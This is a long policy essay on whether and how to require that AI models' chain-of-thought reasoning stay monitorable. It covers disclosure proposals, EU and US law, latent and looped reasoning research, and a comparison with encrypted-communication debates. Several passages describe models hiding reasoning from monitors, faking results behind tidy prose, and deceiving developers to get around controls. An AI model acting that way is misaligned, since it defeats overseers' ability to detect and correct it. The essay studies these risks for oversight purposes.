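A "partial" mark usually means the developer covered only one subject or method, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries rather than raw data.

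Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set is feasible, since at least one developer has reported each indicator, but their table supports a more cautious conclusion. Uplift is the only indicator that anyone reports in full, and outsiders would find it the hardest to verify. Even for uplift, the three companies use different tasks, test conditions and measures, so a reader cannot easily tell whose model is easier to monitor.

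The list also leaves out training pressure on the chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide things. Davies and Bearman gave a measure of that pressure 5 out of 5 for how informative it would be, but only 1 for outside verification. Developers treat their training methods as trade secrets. The disclosures could therefore show that a model's reasoning had become less faithful without showing whether the developer's training was responsible. Davies and Bearman want someone to repeat the audit with deeper access, through either evaluators working inside the companies or an independent verification organisation.

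The public has learned a good deal even from partial reports. OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra in its system card. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Without these voluntary reports, outsiders would have struggled to see that the problem extended beyond one company.

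### Reports on design, and the industry's own norms

Redwood Research proposes that companies report on designs that might weaken monitorability, as well as on the results. The proposal covers every general-purpose model inside a company that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The company would publish the rough range of these models' opaque serial depth, and outside evaluators would verify the figures. It could state the depth as a multiple of a known open-weight model's. Companies would then regularly publish verified comparisons like the one Pachocki made with GPT-4.

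AI agents might also pass unreadable internal data to one another, which depth would not reveal. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to describe how their agents communicate. It also suggests tracking what models can do without writing out their reasoning. A new training method that raised this ability much faster than the model's general ability would be a warning sign.

About every six months, companies would also publish their evidence on monitorability. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish a report with trade secrets removed. They would be more independent than the British institute was with Astra, if they also got enough time.

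Redwood Research's last request is that each company write a policy stating which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design was safe to monitor, and how it would trade performance against monitorability. Committing in advance would make it harder for a company to relax its standard after an attractive result. It would also give auditors something specific to check. They could not check OpenAI's promise, for example, because the company has not named its limit.

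The Frontier Model Forum recommends weaker norms. It asks developers to publish test results and to avoid training chains of thought to look nice. Until interpretability methods offer similar insight, it also asks them to prefer designs that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps. Finally, it asks them to weigh monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and architecture. A developer might, for example, reject a change that made the model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

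Like Korbak and colleagues, the Forum does not recommend publishing raw chains of thought, because companies might then clean them up. Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified outsiders, which would reduce that risk, although a company might still worry about what a government reader would see.

The Forum's design preference applies only "all else equal", and the Forum says that other considerations may override its recommendations. Seven months later, OpenAI, one of the Forum's founders, released Astra, reportedly with a small amount of recurrent depth. Nobody could say whether this broke the norm, because a performance gain might mean that all else was not equal. An auditor needs a firmer rule, even if the company writes it itself.

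### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is optional because developers may demonstrate compliance in other ways. According to the overview, from 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's release, the Commission could request information, demand access to models or order recalls.

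The code refers to written reasoning in examples, which do not oblige developers to keep that reasoning readable. It requires signatories to let qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the developer cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator* (2025), the code's examples of what adequate access could include are chains of thought and a model's internal activations, among others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the code also gives transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of a possible safety measure.

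Under the code's introductory principles, developers should consider "system architecture" when they assess risk, because it can affect how well safety measures work. In context, the phrase seems to refer mainly to the larger system around a model, so it may not cover a change inside the model, such as recurrent depth.

The code's requirement to review safety frameworks could matter more. Signatories must do this at least once a year, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think their framework is no longer adequate, for example because safety measures have become, or are likely to become, "materially less effective". A developer that relies on reading chains of thought and finds its models getting harder to monitor would arguably have to review its framework early. It would then have to update the framework as appropriate and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business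 days of confirming the update.

A signatory also sends the AI Office a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report details how the developer identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. A company whose safety case depended on chain-of-thought monitoring would be expected to discuss that monitoring there. But the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what companies send to the AI Office, so European officials might learn that a model had become harder to monitor while the public did not. This falls short of Ball's proposal, in which experts would report to both.

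### What American laws and commitments require

The leading American state laws deal with severe AI risks in general. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes two of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) explains.

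What companies put in their frameworks may determine how far such laws apply to chains of thought. If OpenAI included its limit on declining monitorability in a published framework, stated as a number, an outside auditor could check whether the company had stayed within it.

Congress is considering a federal version, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require developers above certain levels of revenue and AI spending to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor each year to check that they were following it. The developer could pay for the audit, but the two could not otherwise have a financial interest in each other.

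The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also be reviewed by licensed verification organisations. These would judge whether a developer's safety measures were adequate, not just whether it had followed its own framework. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. An organisation that relied heavily on chains of thought could therefore lose its licence if models stopped writing down the reasoning that mattered.

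The FRONTIER Act lists nine topics for a developer's framework, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but none concerns the form of a model's reasoning. The bill does classify deception as a critical safety incident when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But a developer can report only the deception it notices, and deception is harder to notice when the developer cannot read the model's reasoning. A model that simply wrote less would not meet this definition, because it would not be deceiving anyone.

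TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

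The White House prefers voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June set up a framework for giving the government early access to new models, which Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes as centred on cybersecurity and national security. The administration decided to share the details only with selected companies, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged the president to release the framework. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell whether the government tests how readable a model's reasoning is.

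In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they promised outside evaluation, oversight by a board committee, and internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models. The wording Duball quotes is broad enough to cover chain-of-thought monitoring but does not mention it specifically. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

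According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each of the companies has since agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The audits have no completion deadline and may begin before the companies have settled the standards the auditors will judge them by.

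### Whether disclosure would stop the decline

The obvious weakness of their proposal, which Davies and Bearman acknowledge, is that a developer could report falling scores and do nothing about them. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra, for example, drew heavy criticism, and Senator Chris Van Hollen publicly pressed chief executive Sam Altman about the model, but OpenAI released it anyway. Davies and Bearman concede that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

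Supporters of disclosure reply that publishing monitorability scores regularly would still help. With regular scores, governments and researchers can respond before monitoring fails, and a company that abandons a shared norm cannot easily hide it. Developers may also be more willing to accept the monitorability tax if they can see their competitors accepting it too. Companies already publish system cards, so the added expense should be fairly low.

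The assurance is stronger when reports are frequent. In the earlier example of two developers, A gained overall from switching to opaque reasoning only if it valued each round less than a fifth as much as the one before. Quarterly reports would make each round a quarter long. With annual reports, A could switch secretly and gain 1 in each of four quarters before B responded and A began to lose 4 a quarter. If *d* is the value A puts on each quarter relative to the last, A then gains overall whenever 5*d*<sup>4</sup> is less than 1, or *d* is below about 0.67. A developer that expects a short lead to decide the race could easily be that impatient. Davies and Bearman suggest reporting every quarter or with every new model, which would deter secret switching much better than an annual audit.

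Regular reporting could also encourage companies to improve their scores without improving the reasoning. Davies and Bearman try to prevent this by naming what developers should measure without prescribing a test. A poor result on one indicator might also reveal that a company had trained its model to do well on another. But letting companies choose their tests makes scores harder to compare and allows each company to pick a test that makes its model look good. Financial accounting mostly deals with this through common rules. AI auditors would probably need common rules too, along with tests that companies could not see in advance.

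Disclosure could also help legislatures write firmer rules. To set a minimum monitorability score, a legislature would need comparable results from many models. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have suggested going further by requiring any developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that its model has not become harder to monitor. The requirement would shift the burden of proof to the developer without banning any design outright. Davies and Bearman present it as compatible with their own proposal.

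Such a sequence takes time, and there may not be much left. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that if greater ability alone explains Astra's decline, chain-of-thought monitoring is unlikely to last another year without active efforts to improve it, and might not last six months. The first audits under the Illinois law are not due until 2028.

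## The case against regulating how an AI reasons

Some critics think the law should not regulate the form of a model's reasoning. They argue that readable reasoning will fail as a safeguard whatever the law requires, that it makes models slower and more expensive, and that a badly designed rule could leave overseers worse off than no rule. In the United States, companies could also challenge such a rule in court.

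### A weak foundation for long-term safety

Joshua Achiam thought that protecting chains of thought had been worthwhile, but he objected to making it a principle that they must stay legible to people. He wrote that strategies built on that principle are "definitely doomed" because they will eventually stop working. He considered chains of thought too fragile to rely on and could hardly imagine a worse safety strategy than getting everyone to coordinate around them.

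An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon took the argument further. Roon argued that all models already do some reasoning without text, that the leading ones get better at it every few months, and that the chain of thought is a by-product of current training methods. On this view, it matters only that overseers can monitor a model somehow. Roon expected the lasting solution to come from interpretability tools, and predicted that they would match or beat chain-of-thought monitors within a year. A law that required readable text would then protect an outdated method, and developers would have to spend money on compliance instead of on the better method.

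Greenblatt doubted that strong tools for reading a model's internals would be ready so soon. He pointed out that roon's prediction could also come true in an unwelcome way, if chains of thought lost so much of their value that even a mediocre tool would be more useful. Because people cannot read a model's internals unaided, they might have to rely on one AI to decode another, which Greenblatt found "spooky".

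In his essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives another reason for doubt by comparing the study of AI models to neuroscience. He says researchers can discover how small mechanisms work, but no description that people fully understand captures the behaviour of the whole system. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, agreed with Achiam that chains of thought were fragile but thought it insane to kick away "the rickety scaffolding" before anyone had something better.

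Achiam may be right about the long term and Greenblatt about the next year. If so, the fragility argument is strongest against a permanent rule that names one technique, such as a fixed limit on opaque serial depth. It is much weaker against a requirement to report how well overseers can monitor a model, because a developer could meet that requirement with interpretability tools once those tools worked.

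### What readable text costs

A written token carries far less information than the internal vector used to choose it. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 5,000 16-bit numbers has room for 80,000 bits, nearly five thousand times as much. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, lists this loss of information first among the reasons developers might abandon text. The comparison overstates the loss, since much of what the vector could hold may be of no use to later steps.

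Meta's Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, was an early attempt to avoid the bottleneck. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2, a small model even then, and fed its last internal vector directly back in as the next input. They trained it in stages, each replacing one more written step with these "continuous thoughts". As a check, they also ran the same stages with identical blank tokens in their place.

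| Test | Written reasoning | Coconut | Blank tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (grade-school mathematics) | 42.9%, 25.0 tokens | 34.1%, 8.2 tokens | 24.1%, 2.2 tokens |
| ProntoQA (logic) | 98.8%, 92.5 tokens | 99.8%, 9.0 tokens | 100.0%, 3.0 tokens |
| ProsQA (logic with many false paths) | 77.5%, 49.4 tokens | 97.0%, 14.2 tokens | 96.6%, 8.2 tokens |

Coconut used far fewer tokens than written reasoning on every test. It scored almost nine points lower in mathematics and almost twenty higher on ProsQA, a puzzle the team designed to require planning. Hao and colleagues suggest that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model does not have to commit to one early. But the blank tokens did about as well on both logic tests, so most of the gain there probably came from the training stages. The continuous thoughts clearly helped only in mathematics, where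 written reasoning was still better.

Later studies also found weaknesses in latent reasoning. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers altered the reasoning partway through. Changing written steps had a large effect on the model, while changing Coconut's continuous thoughts had very little, which suggests that they were mostly placeholders. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) notes that this kind of training improved logical reasoning but fell behind written reasoning in mathematics.

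Newer work has surpassed these results. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that earlier methods fell further behind written reasoning as models grew beyond a billion parameters. Their method, LOTUS, puts a block of blank positions between the question and the answer and runs the block through the model several times. Each position is trained to match a token from a written solution. With LOTUS, a model with 3 billion parameters came within a point of written reasoning on GSM8k and did slightly better on average on other mathematics tests. Its thinking phase was 2.5 times as fast as writing compact formulas and 6.9 times as fast as writing prose.

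A law that required AI systems to reason in written text might also forbid designs that researchers can partly read, such as LOTUS. Fan and colleagues could translate LOTUS's internal states back into most of the expected reasoning steps, and sometimes into valid alternatives that were not in the training data. The translation is most trustworthy, though, on problems like the ones they tested, where researchers already know what a good solution looks like.

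*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) tested recurrent depth, the technique reported in Astra, on a model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers, four of which it could repeat. With 32 repetitions, the input passed through the equivalent of 132 layers. The model solved roughly 10% of GSM8k problems, compared with 2% for an otherwise identical model that was trained on the same amount of text but used the four layers once. Both scores were low, and the the second model did far less computation. The finished model reached 42%, while an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters and five times as much training text reached 66%.

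Eight months later, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary ones with 4 and 8 billion on most tests. The looped models stored no more facts per parameter but were better at combining them. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reported that, after further training, the larger looped model solved 26.7% of the problems in a hard 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 3.3% for an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters. These are large gains for the model's size, but it processes each token four times, so it uses roughly as much computation as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. Looping mainly saves the memory needed to store parameters.

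To find out what a loop is worth when both kinds of model have the same computing budget, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models. They gave each looped model an effective size of

*N*<sub>once</sub> + *r*<sup>φ</sup> *N*<sub>rec</sub>

where *N*<sub>once</sub> is the number of parameters the model uses once, *N*<sub>rec</sub> is the number inside the loop, and *r* is the number of repetitions. If φ were 1, running one block of layers four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If φ were 0, the repetitions would add nothing. They measured φ at 0.46. Since 4<sup>0.46</sup> is about 1.9, four runs were worth slightly less than two blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million but cost as much to train as one with a billion. A better way of connecting the loops raised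 φ to 0.65, which is still well short of break-even.

Schwethelm and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, but looped models tend to do comparatively better at reasoning. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November, describes a comparison between a 12-layer block run twice and 24 separate layers. The looped model scored 34.3% on mathematics, against 29.3% for the 24-layer model, but it was worse at predicting text. A looped model with only four layers, run six times, was worse than the 24-layer model at mathematics too, by 4.5 points.

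The published evidence therefore gives no single figure for the monitorability tax. The studies Kahn cited found large savings, while Schwethelm and colleagues found a loss at equal training cost. The guess mentioned earlier was that coordination would probably fail if the advantage were more than threefold. Some of the speed-ups from LOTUS are above that threshold and some are below it, but they apply to the thinking phase of a small model solving school mathematics. Only the leading companies can know the figure for a model of Astra's size. If the reports about Astra are right, OpenAI found at least a little recurrence worthwhile.

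Language also has advantages that may keep it competitive. Aether's essay points out that nearly all training text sets out its reasoning in words, and no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors exists. A model also has to produce emails, reports and code, so one that thought in very different concepts would have to translate them into language. Developers and customers use written reasoning to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and developers use it to build filters against misuse. Errors may also be easier to correct in separate words than in continuous numbers.

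Training is another obstacle. An ordinary Transformer can learn from every token in a passage at once, but a model that feeds its last vector into the next step must finish each step before starting the next. Recurrent depth avoids much of this problem because the loops happen within each token. However, *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that every extra loop adds the delay of another full pass through the repeated layers and, in standard systems, uses more memory. The essay from Aether also cited the lack of any successful large model of this kind as evidence for language. The reports about Astra have weakened that point, though Astra still writes a chain of thought.

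Opponents of regulation can fairly object that a legislature would be imposing a burden it cannot measure. A generous limit on depth might be less of a burden than they fear, however, because the first few loops often bring most of the benefit. Le and colleagues report that going from 8 loops to 16 raised the score of Geiping's model on a test of common sense from 58.5% to 64.7%. Going from 16 to 32 added only half a point and nearly halved the model's text generation speed. Performance on harder tasks keeps improving with more loops, so a limit that barely affects ordinary conversation could still greatly reduce performance in mathematics or programming.

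### How a rule could backfire

An inspector can judge whether text is readable much more easily than whether it is honest. Suppose two models each fake a result, but one reasons in clipped, untidy notes that include "can't fix, fake result", while the other writes three clear paragraphs about careful testing. The second model would score higher for readability, although an overseer would learn more from the first. If the law rewarded high scores, developers would have a reason to train their models towards the second style, which could teach them to hide things.

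A law that required models to explain their decisions would have a similar weakness. A developer could train a model to give plausible explanations after the fact, and an inspector would struggle to tell whether they were true. The model's real reasoning could also move into its internal numbers while the visible text still satisfied the inspector.

False assurance does the most damage when it leads people to relax their other checks. Suppose a company uses two independent monitors. One watches the model's actions and catches 70% of sabotage attempts. The other reads the chain of thought, and the company believes it catches 80%, so together they should miss 6% (0.3 × 0.2). Because the model is officially certified as readable, the company spends less on watching actions, and that monitor's catch rate falls to 50%. The company now expects to miss 10% (0.5 × 0.2). But the model has learned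 to write presentable text, and the chain-of-thought monitor catches only 20%, so together the monitors miss 40% (0.5 × 0.8). With the original action monitor alone, the company would have missed 30%.

A rule could also put careful developers at a disadvantage. Companies that take safety seriously would probably comply fully and accept the monitorability tax, while less careful ones looked for loopholes. The most capable systems could then come from the companies that overseers have most reason to watch.

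Some of these doubts come from people who want to keep reasoning readable. When the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published its report, one member of the team wrote that policy in this area seemed less of "a clear win" than when the project began. The team had focused on new designs that have no chain of thought. As it was finishing, research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, showed that OpenAI's o3 model, which does write out its reasoning, had produced passages that were hard to decipher. A ban on opaque designs would not have prevented this. The team member also raised the possibility, described earlier, that a temporary rule could end in a rush to the designs it had restricted.

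The same person saw signs that developers could reduce unreadable text. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reportedly worked hard to keep its R1 model's reasoning readable. Another idea was to paraphrase a model's reasoning during training so that the model could not come to depend on private phrases.

Whether a rule backfires depends heavily on what it measures. A rule that scores models on neat prose is likely to backfire. A test that hides sabotage among ordinary tasks and counts how much of it a monitor catches is harder to pass with good writing, especially if developers can't see the tasks in advance. A regulator could also require companies to keep fully monitoring their models' actions regardless of readability scores, which would have prevented the worst result in the example. Companies that comply would still be at a disadvantage, which a regulator can reduce only by catching companies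 that don't.

### Speech and trade secrets in American courts

American courts do not yet appear to have ruled on a legibility requirement. A company that challenged one would probably rely on the First and Fifth Amendments. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. The Fifth bars the government from taking private property, which can include trade secrets, without fair compensation.

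The best-known precedent comes from the encryption dispute. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. The government classed encryption software as a munition under its export rules and told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, in the case usually known as *Bernstein v. United States*, and a federal district court held that source code was speech. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and did not give applicants adequate access to the courts.

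*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The panel said it was not deciding whether all software is speech. Later in 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the larger group never ruled. Other decisions still stand, including *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

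These cases would help a researcher whom the government barred from publishing the code for a looped model much more than they would help a company that wanted to sell a service running on one. A limit on opaque serial depth concerns how a machine computes, which looks more like the function at issue in *Corley* than the exchange of ideas in *Bernstein*. Opaque reasoning is also hard to defend as expression because, by definition, nobody can read it.

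A company required to make its model write out its reasoning would argue that the state was compelling speech. A court would first have to decide whether a chain of thought is anyone's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned text that users saw. A company might find it even harder to claim that a hidden chain of thought is its own message.

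Reports written by a company are clearly speech, and the leading case on them is more favourable to developers. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X Corp., which owns the former Twitter, sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit held that the law probably violated the First Amendment. The court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, because the reports went beyond the terms of a commercial transaction and made a company state its views on contested political subjects. It ordered the lower court to block those reporting requirements while the case continued. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

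The ruling matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California. How far it applies depends on what the law makes a developer say. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states have more freedom to make companies disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products. A monitor's catch rate on a standard test seems close to that description. A requirement to say whether a model is "deceptive", or how much hidden reasoning the company considers acceptable, would be easier to challenge under *X Corp.*, because the company would have to give an opinion. Even a test score might become controversial if experts disagreed about what it measured.

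A more direct test began in December 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The decision is preliminary and concerns training data, so it does not settle how courts would treat a required report on reasoning. But it suggests that the broad reading of *X Corp.*, under which almost any compulsory report is suspect, will not automatically defeat an AI transparency law.

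The strength of a trade-secret objection depends largely on who would see the information and what the government promised. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned safety data that a pesticide maker had submitted to win approval for its products, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Disclosing the data could be a taking if the government had promised confidentiality, but not if the company had submitted it knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A state cannot always rely on a company's knowledge of the law, however. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the companies knew the rule when they chose to sell there.

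A developer could plausibly claim its raw reasoning traces and architectural details as trade secrets, particularly since rivals can train their own models on the traces. A law that required developers to publish this material would be much more open to a trade-secret challenge than one that required only test results. California's SB 53 already lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. A legibility law could do the same and let inspectors see the full versions in confidence, though the public would then have to trust the inspectors' account.

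## What each side argued about access to encrypted communication

American courts have hardly begun to consider whether the state may require readable AI reasoning, but officials and technologists have been arguing since the early 1990s about whether it should require readable messages. On 4 December, Mullin (2026) warned in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote* that a defence bill could include the STOP CSAM Act, which Mullin considers a threat to everyone who uses encrypted messaging.

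### The case for lawful access

Officials who want access argue that nothing should be beyond the reach of a search authorised by a judge, a principle much older than computers. Police can force a door or drill into a safe, and a telephone company can connect a wiretap. But when messages are end-to-end encrypted, the company that carries them can fully obey a court order and the police still can't read them.

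Louis Freeh, the FBI's director from 1993 to 2001, told Congress in 1997 that uncrackable encryption would let drug lords, terrorists and violent gangs conspire with impunity. James Comey, who became director in 2013, made the fullest case in *Going Dark* (2014), a speech named after the FBI's term for losing access to communications. He distinguished between intercepting live communications ("data in motion") and reading what a device has stored ("data at rest"). Apple had just announced that many iPhones would encrypt stored data by default, so that even Apple could not unlock them, and Google planned to do the same with Android. Comey compared such a phone to a closet that nobody could open, even with a court order.

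He argued that the usual alternatives were not enough. Investigators can often get metadata, such as records of who called whom, but it does not include what people said. They can ask for copies that a suspect has backed up online, but people with the most to hide are the most likely to avoid making backups. A court might jail a suspect for withholding a password, but someone facing thirty years for child pornography offences would rather serve thirty days for contempt.

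Comey also described cases that depended on evidence from phones. In Los Angeles, text messages proved that a mother had caused her two-year-old daughter's death and that the father knew what was happening. In Kansas, data from a phone helped clear several teenagers accused of rape. But the police were able to read the phones in all of these cases, so the cases show how valuable such evidence can be but don't show how often encryption hides it.

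Comey wanted companies to design access into their products from the beginning, and police to use it openly under court orders. He called this a "front door" and rejected the term "back door". He also wanted one standard for all communication services. A company might lose business if it were the only one to keep its customers' messages readable, much as an AI developer might fall behind by doing the same with its model's reasoning.

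### The wiretap law of 1994

Comey wanted Congress to update the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Congress had passed it twenty years earlier because digital switches and mobile phones were making wiretaps harder. CALEA requires telephone companies to build networks that let them isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to police who have a court order, while protecting other customers' calls. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to existing equipment. In 2005 regulators extended the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

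Congress also limited what CALEA requires. A carrier must decrypt a customer's communications only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. Officials may not use the law to require or forbid a particular design. The law exempts "information services", a category that includes most of the messaging apps people later adopted. Comey complained that thousands of companies provided some form of communication service and most had no legal duty to make interception possible.

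CALEA is probably the nearest American precedent for a law that keeps a technology open to inspection. It specifies what a network must be able to do and leaves the engineering to industry, so it is more like a minimum monitorability score than a limit on opaque serial depth. Its rule on encryption also points to a possible gap in a duty to store reasoning traces. A carrier that holds no key can comply with CALEA without decrypting anything, and a developer whose model writes very little could likewise comply with a storage duty while storing little.

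### GCHQ's silent participant

*Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (Levy and Robinson, 2018) presented a narrower and more technical case than Comey's. Levy and Robinson, both senior mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, conceded that investigators could not expect access every time, and called a government-run escrow system with a global key "catastrophically dumb".

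They proposed six principles. Governments should seek access only when they have a legitimate need and proper legal authority, and when no less intrusive option exists. Investigators should keep up with technology and accept that some data will stay out of reach. Governments should never have unfettered access to users' data, and an employee of the provider should help carry out every request. Access should not fundamentally change how much users have to trust the provider. Experts should be able to examine the system, and the public should know how much the authorities use it. The British government adopted these principles as a framework for its dealings with technology companies, according to the *Written testimony of Chloe Squires*, a Home Office director.

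Levy and Robinson then suggested how access to an encrypted conversation might work. The provider usually runs the system that tells each phone who is in a chat and which devices they are using. Given a warrant, it could add the police to the chat and stop the target's phone from showing that they had joined. Messages would still be encrypted from end to end, but the police would be an extra "end". Levy and Robinson thought this was no more intrusive than the clips that investigators once attached to telephone lines.

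A coalition of civil society groups, security researchers and companies objected in an open letter, which Privacy International's *Ghosts in Your Machine* (2019) reproduces. To add the extra participant secretly, the provider would have to insert a new key into the conversation and change its software to mislead users about who was present. Levy and Robinson were right that the proposal would leave the encryption itself intact. But users also rely on a messaging app to tell them who can read their messages, and the proposal would make that information unreliable. This is hard to reconcile with GCHQ's own principle about trust. Levy and Robinson replied that a provider can already harm its users' security if it chooses, and that a good design would not make this more likely or easier for an attacker to exploit.

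### The case against mandated access

The main objection is that others could also use any way in built for the police. Schneier (2019), in *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal*, wrote that almost all technologists who work on computer security and cryptography believe that eavesdropping features make a system fundamentally less secure. Software can check whether someone has the right key, but not whether that person is an honest officer, a corrupt one or a foreign spy who stole the key. Hackers have broken into wiretap systems that companies built for the police. Comey's "front door" would have the same weakness, even if the law were clear about who may use it.

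Opponents also argue that investigators have plenty of other evidence. A group of security and policy experts at Harvard made this case in the Berkman Center's *Don't Panic* (February 2016). They expected most communication companies not to adopt end-to-end encryption, because these companies earn money from users' data and need to help customers who forget their passwords. They thought metadata would mostly stay unencrypted, since networks need it to operate. They also expected cameras, microphones and other connected sensors to give investigators new ways to watch a suspect whose messages they could not read.

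The forecast about messaging soon looked too confident. WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption for its billion users two months later, and Facebook Messenger began making it the default in 2023. The group's claims about metadata and data held by companies were better supported. For example, Microsoft recommends that customers store the recovery keys for its disk encryption on its servers, and Schneier notes that it gives the FBI access under court orders about twenty times a year. The Harvard group did not deny that investigators were losing something. One of its leaders, the former counterterrorism official Matthew Olsen, called going dark "a real problem" in The Cipher Brief's *Making Progress on the “Going Dark” Debate*.

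Some opponents of mandated access supported letting the police hack a suspect's device under a warrant. The computer scientists Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau argued for this in 2014. They reasoned that all complex software already contains flaws, so police could use those instead of making companies add new ones. Hacking also takes effort for each target, which makes mass surveillance harder.

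Levy and Robinson thought it "daft" to rely on hacking alone. The police would need a stock of unfixed flaws, but the technology industry and privacy groups want governments to report flaws so that companies can fix them. Police demand would also encourage a market in which anyone with enough money could buy the same tools. Bellovin and his colleagues wanted the police to report the flaws they used, which would protect the public sooner but shorten the time each tool was useful.

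### Apple and the FBI in 2016

The best-known test of these arguments involved a locked iPhone. On 2 December 2015, attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The next day the FBI seized an iPhone 5C that Syed Rizwan Farook, one of the suspected attackers, had used for work. The phone had a numeric passcode, made users wait after wrong guesses, and could erase its data after the tenth wrong guess.

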